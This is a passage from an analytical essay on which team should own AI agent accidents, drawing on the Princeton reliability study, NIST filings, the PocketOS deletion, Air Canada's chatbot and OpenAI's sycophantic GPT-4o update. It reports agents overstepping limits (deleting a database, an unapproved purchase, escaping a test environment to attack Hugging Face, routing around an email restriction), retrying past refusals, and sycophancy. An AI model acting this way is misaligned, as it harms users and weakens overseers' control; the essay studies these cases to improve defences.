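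The most persuasive argument for the security label is practical. When an alarm shows an agent searching files for passwords, the person who sees it usually can't tell whether an attacker is steering the agent. If one team handles accidents and another handles attacks, they may have to establish the cause before they know who is in charge. Security teams already run access controls, keep logs and handle emergencies. Revoking the agent's access token makes sense whatever the cause, as supporters of the safety label can reply, but someone still needs the authority to revoke it at any hour.

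The PocketOS case partly supports this argument. Better access control would have prevented the deletion, because a token that could only manage web domains couldn't have deleted a volume.

Better logging would have helped after the deletion. Díaz and colleagues recommend recording an agent's inputs, the tools it uses, the details it passes to them and, where possible, its intermediate reasoning. Reasoning logged before the deletion would be better evidence than the "confession" Crane got later, although a model's written reasoning may not fully explain its behaviour either.

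Human responders couldn't have stopped a deletion that took nine seconds. Mallah argues that a system monitoring a higher-risk agent needs the authority to shut the agent down, because only alerting a person will be too slow. The case for human responders is stronger for recovery. Crane waited more than a day for an answer from Railway, but recovery was quick once Railway's chief executive stepped in. Railway might have acted sooner if it had treated the deletion as a security emergency from the start, though neither company's account proves this.

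Security practice isn't ready for all of this yet. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that companies consider continuous monitoring of agents essential but immature. Mallah points out that standard adversarial tests check for attacks such as prompt injection and will miss an agent that does harm through permitted actions. He recommends watching agents over longer periods to see, for example, whether they collect more data or credentials than their tasks require.

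### Salaries that nobody leaked

The salary example from Anthropic's filing is awkward for this view. The agent worked out employees' salaries from documents it had permission to read. No access control failed, so it isn't obvious what the breach was.

A defender of the security label can reply that permissions are only a means of keeping information secret. NIST defines confidentiality as preserving "authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure", and this company had restricted access to salaries. If the agent tells a junior employee what the head of sales earns, that restriction has failed unless the employee was entitled to know, regardless of which documents the agent read.

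Google has a similar category called "inferred sensitive data", under which a model's correct inference about a person can count as a privacy incident, even if the model used only public data.

This is a reasonable answer, but when people classify by damage, the label can oddly depend on whether the agent happened to guess correctly. Google treats the same inference as a "factuality issue" if it turns out to be false. Suppose an agent estimates somebody's salary at £82,000. The company has a privacy incident if the figure is correct, but a quality problem if the person really earns £64,000, even though the agent did the same thing.

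Anthropic's calendar example is even harder to fit. An agent without email access still got its message to the right person, and no data became less secret, correct or usable. The damage test therefore wouldn't count this as a security matter, but a security team would surely want to know that an agent had found a way around a restriction, because the next message might contain something confidential. The test doesn't cover whether the agent respected the controls, which also seemed the most useful question to ask about the office worker who lied to get past a refusal.

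### Harm without lost data

Many of the harms AI systems cause don't involve damage to data. For example, a chatbot that tells a man with chest pain to wait until morning to seek care can harm him without altering any records.

The chatbot's advice was wrong when the chatbot produced it, and nobody changed it afterward, so it is a stretch to call it a loss of integrity. If every wrong answer were a loss of integrity, a misprint in a cookbook would be a security incident.

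It's better to concede that the security label doesn't cover harm from conversations, as CAISI did when it left ordinary chatbots out of its request. The label can still cover deleted databases and misdirected emails, but it is less general than the safety label, which covers all three.

Agents that control physical equipment are harder to classify. CAISI asked about agents that interact with machinery, and Díaz and colleagues cite changing medical device settings as an example of a powerful action that needs control. Suppose an agent mistakenly doubles the dose on an infusion pump. The stored setting is now wrong, so a security team could call this a loss of integrity. But the important harm is to the patient, and an assessor who considers only the data would see the error as much like a wrong number in a spreadsheet.

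### Attention to attackers

If every accident with an agent counts as a security incident, security teams may have less time for attackers. Suppose a company gets 300 alerts a month about its agents, of which 297 are accidents and three are attacks. An analyst who has just closed 100 accidents may mistake an attack for another one and close it too. An attacker could exploit this by making a hijacked agent's actions look accidental.

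This is a real problem, but moving accidents to another team wouldn't solve it. Somebody would still have to sort the 300 alerts, and a team that handles only accidents may be worse at recognising an attack.

The comments to NIST focused mostly on attackers. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the consensus was that the biggest threat is prompt injection planted in outside material. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), a non-profit that the AI industry supports, put "rogue action" first in its list of concerns and defined it much as Google does. But the only cause it named in that entry was prompt injection, whereas Google notes that rogue actions can also happen without malicious input. The Forum separately recommended work on the reliability of agents in high-stakes uses. CAISI's opening summary mentions hijacking, backdoors and "other exploits", but no accidents.

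The companies' emphasis on attacks isn't surprising, since NIST asked them about security and some of them sell security products. Their filings also don't show how their security teams spend their time. Still, the filings give some indirect support to Qi and colleagues' worry, raised without an example, that an organisation with a strong security bias might neglect accidents. A security team could formally accept responsibility for accidents but spend most of its time on prompt injection.

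A company could reduce this risk by following NIST's risk guide and listing accidents and attacks separately within one security programme, with a separate estimate for each. It could then see whether anyone was working on the accidents. But estimates for accidents need records of past accidents, which the existing rules for recording incidents may not produce. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that US federal incident definitions don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm.

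## The case for calling it a quality problem

People who see AI accidents as a quality problem attribute them to defects in the product, such as a model that misreads a plain instruction, or in the deployment, such as an agent with more access than its job requires. In either case, the remedy is ordinary engineering: testing the system before release, limiting its permissions, keeping backups where it can't reach them, and fixing what breaks. Unlike the security label, the quality label fits a chatbot's bad advice as easily as it fits a deleted database.

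### The argument against the word "rogue"

Companies and journalists often call an agent that does damage "rogue". Bernard Montel, a field chief technology officer at the security company Tenable, thinks the word hides bad engineering. In TechRadar's interview *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026), he argues that AI models have no malice or free will, and that an agent behaving unpredictably is almost always doing what its developers optimised it to do, through a shortcut they failed to foresee.

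Montel thinks the word gives vendors and their customers a scapegoat. He thinks it also shifts attention from strict permissions and sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a program can reach) to debates about moral alignment, and distracts regulators from who should pay for flawed software. The PocketOS case fits his complaint, since Railway's chief executive used the word about a deletion that his company's API had allowed.

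Montel would divide responsibility between the model's developer and the business that deploys it. The developer would be responsible for the model's basic safety and its ability to follow instructions, and the business for the model's permissions and the environment it runs in. A business that gave an agent an unrestricted API key would be liable for the damage. If a vendor promised firm limits and a defect made the model exceed them, the vendor would be liable. Montel cites no case in which a court has divided liability this way.

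Raj Ananthanpillai, who runs the identity-verification company Trua, makes a similar argument in IT Brew's *Should IT pros worry about rogue AI agents?* Discussing the OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that builds machine-learning tools, he called such incidents "purely governance and operational failure". OpenAI had been running the models with reduced safeguards, which supports his view. But the models also got around controls meant to contain them, so "purely" seems too strong.

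Both men work for companies that sell some form of protection, so they have an interest in telling customers that the answer is better controls. Montel's remedies are also the ones a security team would recommend. His argument is therefore a good one against the word "rogue", but a much weaker one for choosing "quality" over "security" as the label.

Calling the harm a quality problem also leaves out its connection to AI safety. An agent that meets its objective by a shortcut nobody wanted is close to the textbook case of specification gaming, which AI safety researchers study. A customer can confine such an agent, but only the developer can train it to take fewer shortcuts.

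### How the Princeton study measured reliability

The best evidence for the quality view is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study of how agents fail as well as how often. The February preprint covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025, and over 500 benchmark runs. The final version covers 15 models, including the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

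The researchers used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA tests general assistants, and they used 165 of its tasks, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench (tau-bench) simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. Nearly half of its 50 airline tasks contained errors, such as wrong answer keys, so the final results use only the other 26.

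The researchers ran each task five times under the same conditions. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was. They used the results to calculate 12 metrics in four groups, which they borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

*Consistency* means that an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Its four metrics compare whether the agent succeeds each time, which types of action it takes, in what order, and how much time and money it uses. New York City's business chatbot lacked consistency because it gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question.

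*Robustness* means that an agent keeps working when conditions change. Its three metrics cover technical faults, changes in the agent's environment (such as a new date format) and rewording. Each is a simple ratio, capped at 1:

robustness = accuracy under the changed conditions ÷ accuracy under normal conditions

If an agent gets 80 per cent of tasks right with the original instructions and 68 per cent with reworded ones, it scores 68 ÷ 80 = 0.85.

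*Predictability* means that an agent can identify when it is likely to fail. Calibration measures how closely its confidence matches its success rate. It should get about 80 per cent of tasks right when it reports 80 per cent confidence. Discrimination measures whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that reports 70 per cent confidence on every task and gets 70 per cent right is perfectly calibrated, but its owner can't tell which answers to check. A third metric, the Brier score, penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination.

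*Safety* has a much narrower meaning here than elsewhere in the debate. It is measured by how often the agent follows a set of rules and how serious its violations are. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Washington Post columnist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. Operator spent $31.43 on an order he hadn't approved, although OpenAI's safeguard required his confirmation.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately, so that a good average can't hide a rare disaster.

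### Two agents that are right 90 per cent of the time

The metric for consistent success, which they call outcome consistency, shows why accuracy isn't enough. For each task, let *p* be the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. The score is the average, over all tasks, of

(2*p* − 1)²

This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Suppose an accounts department does ten kinds of job, 100 of each every month. One agent always fails at foreign-currency refunds and always succeeds at everything else. Its *p* is 0 for those refunds and 1 for the other nine kinds of job. Both values score 1, so its outcome consistency is 1. A second agent has a 10 per cent chance of failing at any job, so its *p* is 0.9 throughout and its outcome consistency is 0.8² = 0.64.

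Both agents get 900 of the 1,000 jobs right. With the first, the department can give the 100 foreign-currency refunds to a person and let the agent do the rest unchecked. With the second, somebody has to check all 1,000 jobs to find the 100 mistakes, which may take as long as doing the work by hand. The second agent also has only a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of doing the same job correctly five times in a row.

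The consistency score should be read alongside accuracy, because an agent that fails every task gets a perfect consistency score. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent solved 16.7 per cent of tasks but scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than GPT-5.5, which solved 71 per cent and scored 0.71.

The preprint also contained an error in this metric. Its formula overestimated the variation between runs, so any task on which the five runs didn't all agree received a zero. The corrected formula gives 0.36 for four successes out of five and 0.04 for three. Four readers reported the mistake, and the researchers fixed it in the final version.

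### Why reliability improved more slowly than accuracy

The main finding held after the correction. Kahn's (2026) Fortune article on the preprint, *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, reports that reliability improved half as fast as accuracy on one benchmark and one-seventh as fast on the other. Kahn gives the faster rate for GAIA, but he seems to have swapped the benchmarks, since Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA.

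Later models follow the same pattern. All the new models in the tracker are clearly more accurate, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 is more reliable than its predecessor. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists accuracies of 62.8 and 79.5 per cent on the two benchmarks, and reliability scores of 0.79 and 0.89. Across all 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80 per cent, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The tracker doesn't yet include more recent models such as Claude Opus 4.8.

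Some of the gap between the two trends comes from how the researchers built the metrics. They designed them so that an agent can't raise its reliability score just by getting more answers right. Most models also already handle technical faults and changed formats well, so the robustness part of the score has little room to rise.

Other causes lie in the models. Larger models can do a task in more ways, so they vary more from one run to the next, and smaller models are often at least as consistent. Progress may also depend on what developers train for. Calibration and rule-keeping have improved noticeably, which Rabanser and colleagues take as a sign that developers train for them, though companies don't publish enough about their training to confirm it. Consistency and discrimination have hardly improved. The most accurate agent in the tracker solved 80 per cent of the tasks, but its score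 for discrimination, the ability to tell which tasks it had solved, was 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

The effect of a misread instruction also depends on the type of work. On τ-bench, an agent chooses from a small set of tools, which limits how far it can go wrong. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead the agent to run a completely different web search, and every later step builds on the mistake.

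The researchers acknowledge that they tested only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and used another AI model to judge safety violations. They also discovered that agents could find GAIA's answers in a file in the test environment or in copies online, and they closed these routes for the final version. In *New Paper*, a plain-language summary, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that reliability may still be improving fast, even though it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If reliability kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 100 per cent in about three years, but they don't expect this because they think going from 99 to 99.9 per cent will be about as hard as going from 90 to 99.

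Some evidence, however, suggests that agents mostly fail in consistent ways. Toloka tested models on routine business tasks and reported, in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, that the best model completed only 52 per cent of them reliably. Most failures were stable, in that a retry produced the same wrong answer, and rival companies' models failed the same tasks in the same way. Toloka sells AI evaluation, and its tasks are private. If Toloka is right, though, many real agents resemble the one that always fails at foreign-currency refunds. That would support the quality view, because testers can find stable defects before customers do.

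Testers would have to repeat the work after every upgrade. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports that versions of GPT-5.6 scored lower than GPT-5.5 on the same 711 workflows, although two of those versions beat GPT-5.5 on most public tests. The newer model often found the right information and then did too much with it, for example by creating duplicate records. Software engineers call this kind of fault a regression and have long run old tests on new versions to catch it.

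### The same evidence under a security label

On 9 March 2026, five of the Princeton researchers and policy specialists sent these findings to NIST. Their submission, Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), addresses the risk from uncompromised models and argues that unreliable behaviour "is a security vulnerability, even absent adversaries".

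The filing gives the example of an airline agent that approves a refund request three times and refuses the same request twice. A quality engineer would call this a defect, with an outcome consistency of 0.04. The filing calls it a security vulnerability because the agent enforces the airline's policies and access controls inconsistently. It also points out that an agent can be a threat without misaligned goals, simply by behaving differently on each run.

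The argument works better for some failures than for others. An agent that sometimes deletes the wrong records clearly threatens the availability of data. A wrongly refused refund leaves all the data secret, correct and usable, so calling it a security failure requires a broader test than NIST's. A customer who learned to keep asking until the agent approved the refund would be exploiting a weakness, but that would be misuse.

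The filing's practical advice would suit either label, since a quality manager and a security manager could run the same tests and use the same pass mark. It recommends that companies set minimum reliability scores that an agent must reach before it leaves the sandbox, repeat the tests regularly, and provide ways to undo an agent's actions. It also proposes incident reporting modeled on aviation's.

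Neither manager should take a high score as proof that an agent is safe. The study deliberately left out attacks and worst-case threats, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended. Such an agent would be reliable by their definition and still do harm every time, which is a reason to doubt that quality testing can replace work on alignment.

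### Air Canada's chatbot

A small legal case from Canada shows what it can mean to treat a chatbot's wrong answer as the company's own failure. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page saying that the airline would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the reduction.

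In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled mostly in Moffatt's favour. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that the company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that customers don't have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

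Like the word "rogue", Air Canada's defence moved the blame from the company to the software. The airline had also begun to treat the answer as a defect. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. There had been no attack, and a team that corrects faulty products was well placed to fix the problem.

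The ruling has limits as a precedent for AI. Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, notes that it isn't a court decision, and *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, points out that the chatbot may not have used AI at all. The ruling found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence, even if the chatbot gave a wrong answer.

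Rabanser and colleagues suggest that their predictability metrics would have detected this kind of failure. That's plausible for a language model that is overconfident about its answers. But if someone at the airline had typed the wrong rule into a script, checking the script against the policy would have been enough to catch the error.

### Defects that nobody can tolerate

Quality work usually accepts some defects. A light bulb factory can replace the one bulb in a thousand that doesn't work, which costs less than trying to make every bulb perfect. Accepting defects looks reckless for an agent that can permanently delete a hospital's records, even if it does so only once in 100,000 tasks, which is an excellent defect rate.

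Even a low error rate per step makes errors likely over a long task. Fortune (2025) quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, comparing a 1 per cent error rate over 5,000 steps to compound interest. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of completing 100 steps without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37 per cent, and the chance of completing 5,000 is practically zero.

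Defenders of the quality view can reply that light bulbs are the wrong comparison, because engineers in dangerous industries set the tolerable failure rate by how bad a failure would be. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation, which aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours but accepts minor faults far more often. In their filing to NIST, they estimate that agents working alone in critical infrastructure will need to be 99.9 to 99.999 per cent reliable, and say that no current agent comes close.

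This answers the objection in principle, but showing that an agent meets such a target is very hard. Running the study's 165 GAIA tasks five times each gives 825 runs. If none ended in disaster and the runs were independent, a statistician could say with 95 per cent confidence only that disasters happen in fewer than about 0.36 per cent of runs (roughly 3 divided by 825). A company whose agents carry out a million tasks a year could still have about 3,600 disasters. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need around three million runs without a disaster, and it would have to start again when the model changed.

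Even that calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that classical reliability engineering needs a clear definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and fixed operating conditions. A brake has all three, but an agent may encounter any web page or instruction, and it can reach the right result in a dangerous way. The quality view is less convincing here because its usual methods depend on knowing what the product is for and where people will use it.

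A summary score can also make rare, serious failures look small. In the study, risk is the share of tasks with a violation multiplied by the average severity of those violations. GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 4 per cent of tasks, with an average severity of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is the worst. Its risk is therefore 0.04 × 0.55 = 0.022, which gives a safety score of about 0.98. A buyer who saw only that score wouldn't know that the average violation was slightly worse than "medium" on the study's scale.

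For irreversible actions, it is better engineering not to rely on the agent's error rate. A company can remove the agent's permission to delete data, keep deleted data for a few days, or require a person to approve the command. TechRadar's interview with Montel describes a workable version in which the company checks a random sample of routine work, but a person must approve any destructive action before it happens. Sampling would be nearly useless for destructive actions, because a company that audits 5 per cent of actions has only a 5 per cent chance of checking the one deletion that matters, and the audit would happen after the data were gone.

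## The case for giving it to trust and safety

Trust-and-safety teams police conduct on social networks, marketplaces and dating apps, and they start by asking who got hurt. The case for making them responsible for AI accidents is therefore strongest when there has been no security breach or software crash. A chatbot might agree with a man who believes that strangers are reading his thoughts, mishandle a message from someone who is considering suicide, or give a 14-year-old diet advice suitable only for adults. In each case the software runs normally and the data are intact, but a person may be worse off.

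### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it put agreement and flattery ahead of accuracy. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

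OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, the company scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

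An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal makes up 80 per cent of the total and users' ratings the rest, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the main signal's share falls to 60 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, although nobody decided to reward flattery.

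None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and the update did well on most of them. Its scores on standard test sets, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good. The small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health.

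After spending time talking to the model, some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against good metrics and launched the update. It later described the launch as "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned a trial phase for volunteers. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates.

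OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already had an entire section against sycophancy, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025). A trust-and-safety manager would recognise this as a written policy that nobody was enforcing.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) instead compared OpenAI's account to "a good outage postmortem" for a "personality bug", which would make the episode a quality problem. The remedy supports his reading, since OpenAI restored an earlier version, as engineers do with any bad release. But customers had favoured the update, and customer approval is a common measure of quality.

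Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, has the same problem with approval ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found that users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions. The Decoder reports that ratings fell below average when people had apparently acted on Claude's moral judgements or used its scripts for personal messages, and some expressed regret. But people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations well, so the users harmed most may be the least likely to complain.

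### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the newest company figures for the share of users in distress. Platformer converted the percentages into numbers of people, using the 800 million who then used ChatGPT each week.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
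| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. The message figure for suicide is also broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

To get these numbers, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sign of distress, asked outside clinicians to review its definitions, and used a system that flags matching conversations. Such conversations are so rare that even a low rate of false positives can greatly inflate the estimates. Suppose 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users will flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. Without a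 correction, the company would report a rate of 0.16 per cent, more than twice the true rate. OpenAI acknowledges that it accepts some false positives to avoid missing too many real cases, and that its estimates may change substantially.

The figures are counts of people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT made them worse. Any population of 800 million includes many people with psychosis. Estimating harm also requires knowing how often ChatGPT responded badly to people in distress, and OpenAI reports only the improvement. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the responses that fell short of its rules by 65 per cent in conversations about psychosis, mania or suicide, and by about 80 per cent in those about emotional reliance. A 65 per cent cut could be a fall from 20 per cent to 7 or from 2 per cent to 0.7, and the first would leave ten times as many bad responses. Clinicians also don't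 always agree on which responses are bad. When they judged the same responses for OpenAI, they agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

Anthropic counts conversations instead of people. Sharma and colleagues used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The first figure measures only potential, because a transcript rarely shows what a person went on to believe or do.

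People without an existing diagnosis may also be at risk. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm linked to chatbots. Only 32.4 per cent mentioned earlier mental illness, while 44.9 per cent described a suspected first episode. Because people chose whether to send in reports, the study can't show how common such harm is or that a chatbot caused it.

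Simulations give a better idea of how the models behave. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, ran more than 50,000 conversations between simulated users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. In August 2026 it reported that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, depending on the model. The range for GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 was 69 to 82 per cent, so excessive agreement was not limited to one company or one bad update. Transluce made many of its simulated users deliberately difficult, so these are not rates for ordinary use. It also tested the older models through developers' interfaces, and they may have behaved differently in the consumer apps.

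### The working method, applied to a product

Trust-and-safety work begins with a written policy that people can apply consistently. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* describes how Scale AI, a company that tests AI systems for businesses, starts each project with a "harm taxonomy", usually of around 15 categories, with examples of safe, bad and borderline output for each. Writing policy for AI products is almost the same work, except that the rules govern what the product says. The borderline examples are probably the most useful part. Transluce found that recent models would still help with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that users were writing about themselves. A rule that only forbids encouraging suicide gives little guidance in such cases.

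The team then estimates how often violations happen. On a social network, reviewers can label a random sample of posts, which also picks up violations that nobody has reported. This step carries over to chatbots too, but it is harder there. If one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, a reviewer who reads 10,000 random messages should expect to find about one, so companies rely on automated detectors and simulated users. A single message may also be the wrong thing to sample, because a mildly agreeable reply can look harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know it is the two-hundredth in a row. *DelusionEval* (2026) describes feedback loops in which a chatbot amplifies early signs of vulnerability over many turns, and notes that existing tests include checks of advice given in a single turn.

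Reviewing user reports works poorly for chatbots. Someone who receives abuse on a social network has good reason to report the sender, but someone whose chatbot wrongly confirms that he has made a great scientific discovery is more likely to thank it than report it. Reports from relatives could help, but relatives usually can't see the conversation.

OpenAI has built a partial substitute. Adult users of ChatGPT can name a trusted contact, and automated systems look for conversations about self-harm. According to tportal's *OpenAI uvodi sustav upozorenja za mentalno zdravlje u ChatGPT-u*, a Croatian news report, a small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to alert the contact, who doesn't receive a transcript. This is a familiar kind of trust-and-safety review, but the reviewers assess whether a person is in danger, not whether the chatbot made things worse.

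Enforcement normally means removing a post or suspending an account. With a chatbot, a company can block a reply before the user sees it, move the conversation to another model, or restrict what some users can do. OpenAI already sends some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer.

OpenAI's protections for minors show that even clear rules can be hard to enforce. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, with rules against romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence and implying that the chatbot has feelings. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, as promised. But with the teen mode on, it failed to refer teenagers to crisis support in more than one in four cases where it should have, and it still talked like a friend to teenagers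 who treated it as a person. Testers also discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and none produced an alert.

OpenAI disputes the result for alerts. It says that linking the accounts and activating alerts can take hours, and that much of the testing may have finished before then, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. Common Sense Media, the non-profit the institute belongs to, replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent could link a child's account in the afternoon and get no warning that evening. The institute takes money from industry, including makers of some products it tests, but says it controls its own findings.

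The last step is appeals, which let a suspended user ask someone to review the decision. A model has no need to appeal, but the process is still useful because a product's rules also affect its users. A novelist may lose help with a dark chapter, and OpenAI's age estimate may put an adult in the teen version. The company could also learn from their appeals where its rules are too strict, which it can't learn by counting harmful replies.

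### Harm that looks like success

The best argument for this label is that trust and safety teams measure harm to people, which other teams' figures can miss completely. OpenAI reported no outage or intrusion over the weekend of the GPT-4o update, and users in its A/B test had liked the new version. A team that regularly sampled replies and counted those that validated a delusion or urged a rash decision would have had a reasonable chance of noticing the problem.

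Usage figures have the same gap. OpenAI says that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that under 2 per cent use it for more than three hours without a break. Those figures are relevant to compulsive use, but they don't measure the harm from a single bad answer about self-harm, which takes only a few seconds to read.

A quality team could adopt the same measurements, but it would need people who can decide what counts as a harmful reply to someone with mania and write that down clearly enough for different reviewers to reach similar answers. OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians for its 2025 work. A company that already has policy writers and trained reviewers has less to build, although most of those staff will know more about harassment and fraud than about psychosis.

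### Sanctions designed for people

The main objection is that trust and safety, like security, developed to deal with bad actors. Its sanctions are meant to remove or deter an offender. When a chatbot reinforces somebody's delusion, the only account the company can suspend is the victim's. Deleting the reply afterwards doesn't undo its effect on the person who read it, and the model may write something similar to the next user.

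Correcting the model means changing its training, its standing instructions or the software around it. The repairs in April 2025 were all changes of this kind, and none needed a content moderator.

Trust and safety teams should keep the measurement and replace the sanctions with changes to the model or product. OpenAI described such a process in October 2025. The company defines a type of harm, measures it, checks the definitions with outside experts, retrains the model or changes the product, and then measures again. Only the retraining and product changes need model builders and engineers, while the rest is close to ordinary trust-and-safety work. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that in long simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI's newer models followed the company's policies in roughly 99 per cent of responses, against 86 per cent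 for an earlier model. This is some evidence that the approach can work, though OpenAI ran the tests itself and measured compliance with its own rules.

The process can prevent harm only if whoever does the measuring can also delay a release. The testers who thought the April update felt wrong were right, but they couldn't stop the launch. A trust-and-safety team that can only send its findings to the model's developers may document harm it can't prevent.

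The label is also of little use in the PocketOS case. Someone could write a conduct rule that forbids agents to delete anything without a request, and count how often they break it, but enforcing the rule would mean limiting what access tokens can do and requiring confirmation, which is work for engineers and security staff. The drivers who arrived to find no record of their bookings weren't users of the AI product that caused the problem, so a team protecting that product's users might never have heard about them.

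## Whether defences differ when nobody is attacking

If a company needs the same protection against accidents as against attacks, the choice between the four labels matters less, because any team given the job would do much the same work. People who favour the safety label expect the work to differ, since accidents happen at a fairly steady rate while attackers keep trying until they succeed. Simple arithmetic shows how big that difference can be, and that a well-meaning agent can sometimes behave more like the attacker.

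### What a 90 per cent check is worth

Suppose a company's agents attempt 10,000 actions a day, and one in 10,000 is harmful by accident. If a check stops 90 per cent of harmful actions, about one gets through every ten days. Most companies could tolerate that if the typical accident is a misfiled record.

An attacker who can try 20 times faces the same check. It stops any single attempt with probability 0.9, so it stops all 20 with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The attacker's chance of getting at least one attempt through is

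1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

A patient attacker has an 88 per cent chance of getting past a check that prevents nine accidents in ten. To cut that chance to 10 per cent, the check would have to stop about 99.5 per cent of attempts.

The accident figure is correct only if agents give up when the check stops them, but agents often look for another way. Suppose a refused agent tries five other routes to its goal, all harmful and all subject to the same check. The chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If every refused agent does this, the chance that a harmful attempt ends in damage, counting the first try, is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent. The company then has an accident roughly every two days instead of every ten, although nobody has attacked it.

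The chance of damage here depends on the number of attempts, whatever the agent's motive, and the company can limit that number. If it halts an agent after a second refusal, the chance of damage falls from 47 per cent to 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. Cash machines use the same principle when they keep a card after three wrong PINs, which stops both thieves and forgetful customers.

### When attempts aren't independent

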